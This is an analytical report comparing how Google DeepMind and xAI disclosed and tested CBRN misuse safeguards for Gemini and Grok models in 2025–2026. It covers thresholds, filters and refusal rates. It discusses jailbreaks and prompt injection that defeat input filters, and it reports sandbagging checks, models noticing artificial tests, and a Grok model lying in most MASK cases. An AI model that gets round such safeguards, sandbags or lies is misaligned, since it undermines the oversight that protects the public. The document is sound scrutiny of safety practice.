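On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties complained about the episode to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The activist group PauseAI UK organised and released their open letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the card lacked detail about external tests and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

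The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every agency and outside group that tests a model, with dates. Croft compared the experimental release to a carmaker inviting the public to report brake failures.

Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks by the UK institute and other third parties. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

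The lawmakers' complaint about outside testers was stronger than their complaint about the delay. The pledges, as Nolan and Kahn quoted them, required a report on each major release but set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still counts. A card published after hundreds of millions of people have the model is of limited use for judging the release, though that is partly a weakness of the pledge. At Seoul, however, companies had also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their risks, and Google took five months to name any, doing so only after a public letter. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, said his group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but was also concerned about other companies.

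### Deep Think sets off the alert

By the time of the letter, Google had already published a much more informative card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that works through several hypotheses in parallel before answering. Google released Deep Think and its card on 1 August.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough knowledge of certain CBRN scenarios and stages to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google had not determined whether the model had reached the level itself, which required further study. Because it could not rule this out, Google added protections as a precaution, as Anthropic had done in May and OpenAI two weeks earlier.

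In the May card, Google DeepMind was confident that no model built before the next regular round of tests was likely to reach the CBRN threshold, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were below the alert. Less than three months later, Deep Think set off the alert, and it was already unclear whether the model had reached the threshold, so there was no warning time. To allow for sudden jumps, Google had promised extra tests when a model improved exceptionally, and it ran the full set on Deep Think for that reason. The tests worked as intended, but the gap between alert and threshold was narrower than the May card implied.

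Google justified the release with an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. According to the card, this argument shows that the new mitigations "address the risks we have identified". Google did not publish the safety case, even in redacted form, or the threat models it used in its tests. Readers can therefore see the list of measures and Google's conclusion that they suffice, but not its reasoning.

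### Five mitigations

Google lists five mitigations in a table and expands on each in a later section of about a page.

| Mitigation | Google's short description | What the later section adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Experts inside and outside Google work out the crucial bottlenecks for a low-resourced attacker | Bottlenecks are complex steps that an attack cannot succeed without; Google asks whether AI gets people through them who would otherwise be stuck |
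| Model-level and system-level interventions | Measures that prevent dangerous answers with minimal effect on harmless ones | They work alongside rate limits, and Google can update them rapidly |
| Usage monitoring | A multi-tiered system for finding egregious misuse | It runs offline; an automated process flags conversations and people, including CBRN experts, review them |
| Account enforcement | Limiting or disabling abusive accounts | It follows human review, and only for egregious cases |
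| Red-teaming of the mitigations | Testing the whole suite, including against jailbreaks | Testing is continuous and covers both universal jailbreaks and ones that work on a single question |

Only the middle three act on a user. Threat modelling tells Google what to block, and red-teaming tells it whether the blocks work.

The later section also contains the closest thing in the card to an argument. Google reasons that making a CBRN weapon takes a long time, so an attacker would need many interactions with the model, and each one gives Google another chance to notice. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same premise, and none of the three presents a test of it. Google covers the point in two sentences, while Anthropic wrote pages on it, including on what would happen if the premise were false.

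The rate limits are a useful addition, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI emphasized them. They should mainly hinder attackers who are still looking for a working jailbreak. Someone who already has one could spread a few dozen questions over some weeks and stay under almost any limit. But if an attacker needed about 1,500 attempts to get 30 answers, as in the ChatGPT agent example, a limit of ten questions a day would stretch the work to five months, with the offline monitors running throughout. Google doesn't publish the actual limit, so this example only shows why one could matter.

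Google gives few other details. It does not explain whether the "interventions" are refusal training, classifiers that read requests, classifiers that read answers, or a combination. It does not report what share of dangerous requests it blocks, what share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake, how many hours red-teamers spent, or how many jailbreaks they found. Nor does it say how many days "rapidly" means, what it does about a banned user who opens another account, or whether a legitimate virologist can apply for fewer restrictions.

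The card does report how the model behaves under Google's general content policies. In automated tests, Deep Think's text answers violated these policies less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, by 16.3 percentage points. However, Deep Think scored 9.9 points worse at following instructions while staying safe, because it sometimes refuses harmless requests. Google does not connect these refusals to the new CBRN measures, and the scores cover too many subjects to show whether those measures work.

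Google DeepMind wrote that its protections for model weights were already "aligned with" Security Level 2 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, but did not describe those protections in the card. Its framework requires no higher level for this threshold. Anthropic claims stronger security at a comparable point, since its ASL-3 standard is meant to keep out criminal gangs and corporate espionage teams.

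### How Google tested what Deep Think knew

Google used three kinds of CBRN test, and ran them without the new mitigations.

The simplest tests were multiple-choice questions from outside benchmarks: an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, and three sets from LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology such as planning a cloning experiment. Google ran each set 100 times, shuffling the answers, and averaged the scores, because models can favour an answer for its position. Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model on all of them. Google treats a low score as reassuring and a high one as inconclusive.

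The second kind were open-ended questions that specialists graded by hand. They ranged from questions a layperson might ask to ones only someone with a PhD and years of experience could answer, and covered different attackers, equipment and intended harms. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models, and sometimes more accurate ones, but again it did not consistently get past every bottleneck.

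Google's own open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear subjects but not chemistry, though it noted that its outside testers do cover chemistry. Anthropic's first classifiers and OpenAI's content categories had a similar gap, so none of the three companies had published much about chemical weapons by August, even though all their thresholds include them.

Google's main reason for declaring that the model had reached the alert threshold was a red-teaming exercise by experts, together with the model's general abilities. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through specific attack scenarios with the model, looking at everything a low-resourced attacker would need. Google then asked them how much more likely an attack would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the attacker would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack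 was to succeed in the first place, but judged that the model gave "substantial uplift" in some parts of the process compared with web searches.

Fifteen informed opinions are a reasonable basis for a precaution, but they are a weak measurement, and Google did not publish the estimates. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it described no trial in which beginners attempted a task with and without the model. The outside testers had only interim results by launch. They found that the model's answers were specific and sometimes actionable, but also prone to errors that only an expert would spot. Those errors matter because the threshold concerns non-experts.

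### Gemini 3 Pro turns the alert off

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and put the safety material in a separate 25-page document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google reported that its "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think never reached CBRN Uplift Level 1, and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold that Deep Think reached in August.

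Google deserves some credit for returning to the original question of whether its model needs the protections it applied as a precaution. Anthropic stopped trying to prove that each new model needs its protections, and OpenAI still treats its main models as High, so Google is the only one of the three to have replaced a precaution with a finding. But it reported the finding in a single clause, with no date, data or description of the analysis. The August card has pages of evidence for the doubt, but Google has published nothing comparable to show how it was resolved.

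Between the two models, Google had also rewritten the threshold, in version 3.0 of its framework, published on 22 September.

| Part of CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Wording for Deep Think, August 2025 | Wording for Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "a low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the help is | The model can "significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
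| What follows from it | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Compared with | Not using generative AI (in a footnote) | Not stated in the report's definition |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |
| The level itself | Undecided in August, "not met" by November | Not reached |

An alert threshold is set relative to the level above it, so moving the level also moves the alert. Google DeepMind (2025) said the change was meant to "sharpen" its definitions and single out the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it described the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm.

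### Did the model, the evidence or the definition change?

The new definition replaces the old criterion rather than simply loosening it. The old one was about what a person becomes able to do, while the new one is about expected harm, usually understood as the extra chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3% with a weapon that would kill 1,000 people. Tripling the chance sounds like a "substantial increase" in ability, but it adds only 20 expected deaths per attempt (0.02 × 1,000). If another model raises the chance from 1% to 1.1% with a pathogen that would kill ten million, the increase in ability is slight, but it adds 10,000 expected deaths per attempt (0.001 × 10,000,000).

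Under the new wording, Google would worry more about the second model, which seems right. Including medium-resourced attackers also widens the definition. But outsiders can no longer apply it, because they would need the scenarios, the estimated harm for each, and the point at which harm becomes "severe". The report contains none of these figures, and Google calls such estimates highly uncertain, since there is so little history to base them on.

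Red-teaming experts also now had a written summary of what the internet alone would provide at each stage, which they could use as a baseline for judging the model. They found "minimal uplift" in all four domains, including chemistry, mostly from saving time. The model's nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was already on the web. Outside testers reached similar conclusions on chemistry and biology. They found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but gave others minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

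Google also considered early results from a randomised trial of novices doing physical laboratory work, a kind of test that the earlier cards lacked. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated it and helped to fund it. Some novices used language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. The trial is a much more direct test of how far a model helps novices in practice than a quiz or a written plan, since beginners are likely to struggle with handling materials. However, Google did not report how the two groups did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is older and weaker than both Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro.

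A difference between the models is the weakest explanation for the change. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, especially on the cloning questions, and about as well on the virology test, so it probably does not know less. Deep Think might still have been more useful for long planning tasks, because it explores several approaches before it answers, but Google does not make this argument.

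Google most likely lowered its estimate of the risk because it changed both the definition and the way it gathered expert judgement. It could have shown how much each change contributed by judging both models under both definitions, but it did not publish that comparison. It came closer for cyberattacks, reporting that Gemini 3 Pro still triggers the alert under the revised framework.

Most of the tests used a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google ran limited extra CBRN tests on the final version and saw no reason to repeat the rest. It also checked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it realises it is being tested. It found none, although in several tests outside CBRN the model's written reasoning showed awareness that the setting was artificial.

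### The second half of the report

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold but kept its CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution. It describes them in about two pages near the end, which are in some ways less specific than the August card.

The guardrails "may include" filters on users' queries that guide how the model responds, fine-tuning to align its answers with safety guidelines, and the filtering and processing of inputs. The wording leaves open which of these Google uses for biology. An output filter added a good deal of protection in Anthropic's tests, but the report names only input filters and leaves unclear whether Google also filters outputs.

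Google was clearer about which answers break its rules. An answer breaks them if it gives concrete help with an attack. It is acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook, and the model may help with educational, research and defensive requests. Google's examples all come from cybersecurity, where the model will discuss known vulnerabilities but is not meant to help target a particular organisation. Google gives no examples for biology, where the distinction is harder to make because a textbook fact can look much like a missing step in a protocol.

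The most detailed passage on defences covers prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a web page or email hijack the model. Google lists several measures, including classifiers and requests for user confirmation. These protect users from outsiders but do not stop a user who wants help making a weapon.

Google DeepMind wrote that internal and external red teams continually test the mitigations against universal and single-question jailbreaks, but again gave no results. This part of the report omits the two-tier usage monitoring, account disabling, rate limits and safety case described in August. Google may well have kept all of them, since it probably would have said so if it had dropped its monitoring, but a reader of the November report alone would not know they existed. The security passage lists controls such as access management, physical security and a reward programme for reporting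 vulnerabilities, but no longer mentions a RAND level.

### The 2026 framework

On 17 April 2026, Google issued the Google DeepMind *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the framework's fourth version in under two years. Its main addition is the Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of threshold that Google uses in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these thresholds mark the point where risk has become significant but is still below a Critical Capability Level, and a model that reaches one triggers an assessment and mitigations in proportion to the risk.

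Tracked levels address a gap in the older framework. In November, Google's thresholds did not require its precautions for Gemini 3 Pro, because the model was below both the critical level and the alert threshold. If Google sets a tracked level for CBRN, its own policy would require it to keep protecting such a model.

Version 3.1 also raises the security requirement for misuse risks from RAND's Security Level 2 to Google's own Security Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic had argued publicly over these attackers, among others, in 2025, when it narrowed the list of insiders it promised to stop. The addition suggests that the level Google claimed for Deep Think did not adequately cover them.

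## What did xAI publish about Grok's safeguards, and when?

xAI published nothing about Grok 4's safeguards when it released the model on 9 July 2025. On 20 August, 42 days later, it issued a short model card and a revised risk framework. Google had taken 22 days to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### A draft for some later model

xAI had promised more than this in February. In its draft framework, xAI (2025) wrote that the policy would apply to "future models not currently in development" and that an updated version would follow within three months. The deadline of 10 May passed without one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported the lapse three days later. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) added that xAI had not explained in the draft how it would identify and implement mitigations.

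The draft's limit to future models turned out to exclude Grok 4. In a disclosure about training data at the end of the year, xAI wrote that Grok 4 had begun training around September 2024, so the model was already in development when the draft came out in February. xAI therefore launched its most capable model with no published safety policy that covered it.

### The launch and the criticism

In *Grok 4*, Willison (2025) complained the day after the model's release that it had no model card. An earlier Grok model had made antisemitic posts on X that same week. Willison at first guessed that xAI had caused this by editing the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. He also quoted a reply from Ian Bicking, who thought that a model this easy to push into racism pointed to a much looser approach to safety than other companies take. The episode did not involve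 weapons, but xAI would soon present a system prompt as one of its main safeguards.

A week later, Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that earlier versions of Grok had also come out without published safety tests. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for additional safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that the company had tested the model on "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed or would be published.

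Marks works for a competitor, but xAI's own card later showed that his last question was justified. xAI wrote that it had deployed filters because of Grok 4's strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so the results did call for additional safeguards. It did not say when it had switched the filters on, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were running during Grok 4's first six weeks.

### The safeguards in the August card

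xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has seven pages before the references, and these also cover lying, political bias, hacking and persuasion. For misuse, xAI describes a refusal policy, a system prompt and input filters.

Under xAI's refusal policy, Grok should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, especially those involving CBRN or cyber weapons. xAI explains that a model has little context and often cannot tell malice from curiosity. That is a fair reason to avoid refusing too much, but someone planning harm could ask why a virus culture failed without revealing any intent. The policy would let Grok answer, so only the filter could stop a misuser who words requests carefully.

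The system prompt contains the refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. According to xAI, Grok reasons through this text before answering, which greatly reduces harmful answers and defeats common jailbreaks. xAI did not publish the answer rates without the prompt, so readers cannot tell how much the prompt helps. The anti-misuse instructions apparently entered the system prompt only in late August, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and xAI published them later. If that is right, Grok 4 lacked a measure that xAI considers very effective for about its first six weeks.

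The filters are separate models that read requests on both the consumer products and the API. In its August framework, xAI lists five critical steps on which they should block detailed help:

- planning a biological or chemical weapon
- getting around supply controls
- acquiring or making agents that appear on official control lists
- understanding how to alter traits such as transmissibility
- carrying out certain laboratory methods with pathogens that infect animals

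xAI drew up this list with SecureBio, RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

The list is the best part of xAI's disclosure. It is more specific than anything Google published, and it covers chemical weapons, which the filters Anthropic and OpenAI had described did not. But xAI describes only input filters in the card, although the framework also mentions output filters. An output filter helped a good deal in Anthropic's tests, so it matters whether Grok has one.

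xAI also left out several layers that the other developers described. It mentions no bug bounty and no review of suspicious accounts. It may revoke a user's access if it learns that someone is using its systems in an imminent, seriously harmful event. It also monitors Grok's public replies on X, though someone planning an attack would presumably ask in private, and xAI acknowledges elsewhere in the framework that private use is hard for others to report.

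### What the zeros measure

xAI tested refusals on thousands of its own harmful requests, with another model grading the answers. Grok 4 answered 0.00 of them through the API and 0.00 on the web. When xAI added jailbreaks to the user's message, the rates were 0.00 and 0.01. A jailbreak in the system prompt, which only API customers can write, gave 0.01.

These are fractions rounded to two decimal places, so 0.00 means fewer than one in 200. If there were 3,000 requests, Grok could have answered up to 14 of them. That is a very good score, but these requests were fairly easy to refuse because every one demonstrated "clear intent" to commit a crime. The set covered crimes of all kinds, and xAI did not report a separate rate for biological or chemical weapons.

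A real misuser would probably hide his purpose and might keep trying for weeks. xAI's test gives little evidence of whether Grok's safeguards would stop him, because xAI did not report how many jailbreaks it tried, how recent they were, or whether any skilled person had spent time trying to find a new one. The card does not mention universal jailbreaks, the main worry at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The refusal rates also do not cover the filters. xAI did not report what share of weapons questions the filters caught or what share of ordinary biology questions they blocked by mistake. The filters were the most important safeguard, because a careful misuser could get past the refusal policy.

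Three months later, xAI disclosed a mistake in its refusal test. The Grok 4 card describes requests in six languages, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that results in earlier cards covered only the English ones. On the corrected test, the two versions of Grok 4.1 had answer rates of 0.07 and 0.05. xAI rightly warns against comparing these with the older figures, since the model had changed too. But the zero answer rates reported in August were evidence about English requests only, and models often refuse less reliably in other languages.

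Grok did worse as an agent, using tools to take a series of actions. On AgentHarm, a public set of malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, Grok 4 complied with 14% of requests without any jailbreak. xAI nevertheless describes this result as similar to the chat result, where Grok refused "almost all" harmful requests.

### From expert-level biology to "low risk"

xAI removed the safeguards to measure what Grok 4 could do. The table sets the results beside the example limits in the February draft and the scores of human experts, some of which xAI gave only in the Grok 4.1 card. BioLP-Bench asks a model to find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol.

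| Test | Example limit, February draft | Grok 4, API | Grok 4, web | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 15% | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | 20% | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 87% | 88% | 61% |
| WMDP, chemistry | None | 83% | 85% | 43% |

xAI wrote plainly that Grok 4 had "expert-level biology capabilities" and called them its area of highest concern. No other developer put it so bluntly that year. The higher VCT score on the web may come from search tools, which xAI later said it expected to raise a model's results, and if so the ordinary consumer product was the more capable one.

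The comparison with experts needs care because xAI used only the text questions from VCT, whereas the draft describes the experts' 22.1% as a score on questions with images. xAI also wrote in November that the human baselines probably underestimate experts who know a particular subject well. Even so, scores of 60% and 71% are far above 22%.

In the draft, xAI said safeguards are adequate "only if" Grok's benchmark performance stays within the stated thresholds. If the example thresholds applied to the model without safeguards, Grok 4 would have failed by a wide margin, scoring four times the limit on VCT. GPT-4 would also have failed, since xAI listed its WMDP biology score as 82.2%, beside an example threshold of 65%. xAI therefore probably meant the thresholds to apply to a model with its safeguards on, but it never published such scores for Grok 4, and by August it had dropped the thresholds.

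The card uses the phrase "low risk" twice. One use comes directly after xAI says it did not test radiological or nuclear abilities, and xAI bases that judgment on international controls against the spread of nuclear weapons. Those controls restrict materials and secret information, so they offer no reassurance about biology, where much of the knowledge is public. In the other, xAI concludes that Grok 4 presents a low risk overall "with these mitigations".

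For biology, that verdict of low risk depends entirely on the mitigations. In the same card, xAI wrote that frontier models significantly lower the barrier to creating biological weapons, and that Grok 4 beat human experts on the tests xAI used. So by xAI's own account, the risk would not be low without safeguards. Rating it low requires evidence that the safeguards hold against someone trying to break them, and xAI supplied almost none. In its summary, xAI said the mitigations "curtail a majority of the risk", which could leave nearly half of it.

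xAI could have argued that high scores do not translate into real help for a beginner. It notes that the tests measure knowledge and that a high score does not necessarily mean more risk. But it ran no trial with novices and did not develop the point into an argument. For hacking, by contrast, its reasoning is complete, whether or not one accepts it. Outside testers found Grok weaker than a human professional at full attacks, so xAI considers the refusal policy sufficient.

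### One answer in twenty

The framework of 20 August contains a single numerical test for misuse. xAI worked with SecureBio to build a private set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and xAI will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

The other developers' capability thresholds are based on what a model could do for a misuser without safeguards. xAI instead measures how often the finished system gives a restricted answer, whatever the model knows. One advantage is that xAI does not have to decide whether its model has crossed a vaguely worded line. Another is that it has committed to a number, which Anthropic declined to do when it had to define "robust".

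The same number applies to weak and very strong models, but an occasional leak is much less worrying from a model that scores below virologists on VCT than from one that scores three times as high. An average also doesn't show which questions get through. If the 5% included the step where beginners usually get stuck, blocking the other 95% would offer little reassurance.

Attackers can also ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, getting 30 answers would take about 600 attempts. OpenAI's argument for its layered safeguards relies on noticing and banning people who fail that often. xAI described no such system for private chats, so the attacker would mainly lose time on the 570 or so failures.

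The most serious gap is that xAI does not specify whether the limit applies with or without jailbreaks, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. A system that answered 1% of plain questions and nearly all questions wrapped in a good jailbreak could meet the limit only if jailbreaks were excluded. The post also notes that xAI did not report whether Grok 4 met the limit, and considers the limit nearly meaningless because meeting it is little evidence of safety. That seems slightly harsh, since a system that failed on plain questions would clearly be unsafe. AI Lab Watch's review of four developers doubts xAI's claims about its safeguards more generally.

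The framework also allows exceptions. xAI may exempt vetted users. The February version gave only safety auditors as an example of these users, and the August version adds "large enterprise customers under contract". xAI may also release a model if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark. The August version weakened or dropped some February promises. It no longer promises that internal and outside red teams will attack Grok's safeguards. In February, xAI said it would "immediately" notify the police of an imminent threat, but in August it said it may do so if it decides this is warranted.

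### Three more cards in 2025

xAI published its next cards faster. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a programming model, came out six days after the Grok 4 card, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for a cheaper general model, in September. Where the table gives a range, the card covers more than one version of the model or kind of attack.

| Model and date of card | Harmful requests answered | The same with jailbreaks | AgentHarm requests answered | VCT | Weapons questions the filter missed |
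|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 20 August | 0% | 0–1% | 14% | 60–71% | Not given |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 26 August | 0% | 0% | 17% | 28.7% | Not given |
| Grok 4 Fast, 19 September | 0% | 0–1% | 8–10% | 54.5% | Not given |
| Grok 4.1, 17 November | 5–7% | 0–2% | 4–14% | 61% | Biology 3%, chemistry 0%; under attack, 20% and 12% |

xAI justified releasing Grok Code Fast 1 mainly by pointing out that it is weaker than Grok 4 and so does not meaningfully change the risk. It still beat the expert baseline on VCT, though it scored only 19.9% on BioLP-Bench. The comparison is reasonable if Grok 4 is safe, but it brings in no new evidence that Grok 4 is.

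xAI released its programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, even though it exceeded the framework's other numerical limit. That limit, for loss of control, requires a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9%. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but the framework, then six days old, has no exception for programming models, as the LessWrong critique observes. If xAI can set aside one limit this easily, its 1-in-20 limit on weapons questions is less reassuring.

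xAI published the first figures for its filters with Grok 4.1, three months after first describing them. It had trained a new input filter on synthetic and real data, using Grok to generate attacks. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and no restricted chemistry questions when they were asked directly. Under prompt injection, which here presumably means adding text to a request to mislead the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions.

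xAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavorable figures alongside the favorable ones. The filter's 3% miss rate is well below the limit of 1 in 20, but its 20% miss rate under attack is four times the limit. Grok may still refuse some of the questions the filter misses, so the whole system may do better than the filter alone. To stay within the limit under these attacks, Grok would have to refuse more than three-quarters of the biology questions that got through (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). But its refusal policy is about clear intent, and a question seeking restricted knowledge may not show it. xAI published no figure for the two layers together.

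Oddly, jailbreaks appear to make the model safer in the Grok 4.1 results. It answered 5–7% of plain harmful requests but no more than 2% with a jailbreak added. xAI's description of the test suggests that the jailbreak figures may count only requests that Grok refused at first. If so, an attacker who tried both methods against the thinking version would get answers to about 9% of the requests (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.02). Alternatively, the jailbreaks may have been so familiar that they alerted the model. Under either explanation, the low jailbreak figures are not very reassuring.

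### The frameworks after August

xAI's framework dated 30 December 2025 was partly a response to a new California law. It kept the critical steps and the 1-in-20 criterion, and most of the additions were procedural. The employees responsible for each risk must now carry out periodic audits and watch for critical incidents, using internal alerts and public comments on X. Reviews before release cover benchmark results and how well the mitigations work, and xAI also reviews catastrophic risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The framework named a few security practices, such as encrypting the model weights. The August version had only one sentence on security, which claimed protection against thieves not working for a state.

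The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 follows the terms of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI committed to a full risk assessment of its leading models at least once a year and said it may run smaller evaluations in between, for example after a serious incident. It also named state-sponsored attackers among those its security should address. This goes further than what Anthropic promised under ASL-3, but xAI supports it with only a few paragraphs.

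But the section on CBRN risks no longer contains the 1-in-20 limit, the named benchmarks or the list of critical steps. xAI now judges whether a risk is acceptable using "risk tiers" and safety margins, without saying in that passage where any tier begins. The 2025 criterion was crude, but it was specific enough for outsiders to ask whether xAI had met it.

### The 2026 cards

xAI explained its refusal training in more detail in the *Grok 4.20 System Card*, published in April 2026. Grok first learns from examples that reason about the policy, then practises on harmless and harmful requests. Outside evaluators had tested an early version, but xAI did not name them or report what they found. The company repeated, almost word for word, its November claim that the input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge, but this time gave no miss rates.

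xAI also repeated its statement that its model did worse than human experts on CloningScenarios, a test of difficult genetic cloning problems. This had been true of Grok 4.1, but the new model scored 67% against the experts' 60%. The error is small, but it makes the model look less capable in biology than it was.

This card reports an automated audit in which a testing tool built detailed scenarios to pressure the models into cooperating with misuse. In chat, Grok 4 cooperated in 19% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 33% and Grok 4.20 in 14%. The scenarios were not specifically about weapons. Still, Grok 4 had a 0.00 answer rate on xAI's harmful requests in August, so that result depended heavily on the choice of test. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, more than its predecessors. xAI attributes this to the model's getting better at following system prompts,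 an improvement that also helps attackers who write the system prompt.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed in July. It contains the first published results for CBRN questions with every safeguard switched on, which is close to what had been missing since the beginning. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions, 96.7% of the chemistry ones and 97.9% of the radiological and nuclear ones. Under a regularly updated collection of jailbreaks, some of them spread over several messages, it complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. That last figure covers all harmful subjects, so there is still none for weapons questions under attack.

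xAI described the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold", but did not state the threshold. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on VCT without safeguards, more than Grok 4 scored through the API when xAI called its biology expert-level. xAI also concluded that the model offers limited help to "an already-trained actor", whereas the other developers' thresholds are mainly about novices, who have more to gain.

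### A test with the hazard hidden

xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), posted on 1 September, reported an independent test of the company's next model, Grok 4.6. LatchBio, which benchmarks AI systems on biological work, had paired routine tasks with 46 that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, for example in an attached data file or behind a misleading label. A model that reacts only to alarming words would block the harmless tasks and help with the dangerous ones.

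Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. According to xAI, no other model in the test scored above 50% on both. This is a good result on a hard test, and much better evidence than a count of refusals on openly criminal requests. But Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about 41% of the dangerous tasks, which were disguised, while Grok 4.5 missed only about 2% of the dangerous biology questions in xAI's own set.

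In the post, xAI wrote that it considers wrongly refusing legitimate biology requests as serious a risk as helping a misuser, because over-cautious models could slow the detection of outbreaks. Developers rarely state this trade-off so openly, and it probably explains why xAI has aimed for narrow filters since 2025. xAI also described monitoring individual users for patterns of misuse after release. In April, it had written that it was still exploring real-time monitoring. It did not report how many users it had caught or banned.

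## What did each developer withhold, and for what reasons?

In the main documents on their 2025 safeguards, none of the four developers published a count of the people it had banned for seeking help with a weapon. They differed in how openly they acknowledged such gaps. A developer can say that it has cut something, refer to an internal document that readers cannot see, or omit the subject without saying so.

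Anthropic says on the second page of its safeguards report for Claude Opus 4 that the document is "a redacted version" of the internal one.

Google DeepMind did not publish the safety case it relied on. In the Deep Think card, it wrote that its new mitigations, "based on an internal safety case", address the risks it had identified. The card gives this conclusion without the argument behind it.

The best example of an unexplained omission is in the Grok 4 card. xAI reports that it has deployed "narrow, topically-focused filters across all product surfaces" against the misuse of Grok for biological weapons, but it does not report how well the filters worked.

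xAI's silence about filter testing is the hardest gap to deal with, because readers can't tell whether it withheld results or never measured its filters. A journalist or regulator can ask Google for its safety case by name, but can only guess what to ask xAI for.

### The reasons they gave

Anthropic says the full version contains more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that it is still refining. It introduces these reasons for its cuts with "such as", so there may be others. In an appendix, it gives a fourth, writing that it has documented how it meets its standard on partners' platforms but will not share this "for confidentiality reasons".

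The text does not mark its cuts with black bars, brackets or notes, so readers can rarely tell where they are. The appendix, which matches evidence to the seven criteria in Anthropic's policy, identifies two gaps: the partners' platforms, and the details of the threat models, which are "internal only". Elsewhere readers have to guess. For example, the passage on offline monitoring is one short paragraph with no results. Anthropic may have cut the results, or it may not have had any yet.

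The weakest of the reasons is that an analysis was unfinished. A half-checked number can mislead people, and staff might write fewer drafts if they knew every one would become public. But Anthropic published one preliminary analysis, the trial with 24 novices, under the title "Preliminary Results". That result suited the company, since the jailbreak seemed to have made the model much less useful. Nothing suggests that Anthropic held back less flattering drafts, but readers can't rule it out. The reason also applies only while the work is unfinished. Anthropic has presumably now finished or dropped whatever it was refining in May 2025, and could tell readers which.

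OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its ChatGPT agent card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. It says the internal report contains details unsuitable for publication, "such as information potentially useful to attackers". This is the only reason it gives, though "such as" implies there may be others. Because the section is a summary rather than a redacted copy, it doesn't show where details were left out. OpenAI adds that the internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's finding that the safeguards were good enough, so the group had more information than the public does.

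OpenAI is more precise about what it withholds on prompt injection. It omits details of specific attacks and the fixes it made to avoid giving future attackers "a roadmap", and it warns that its list of protections is incomplete.

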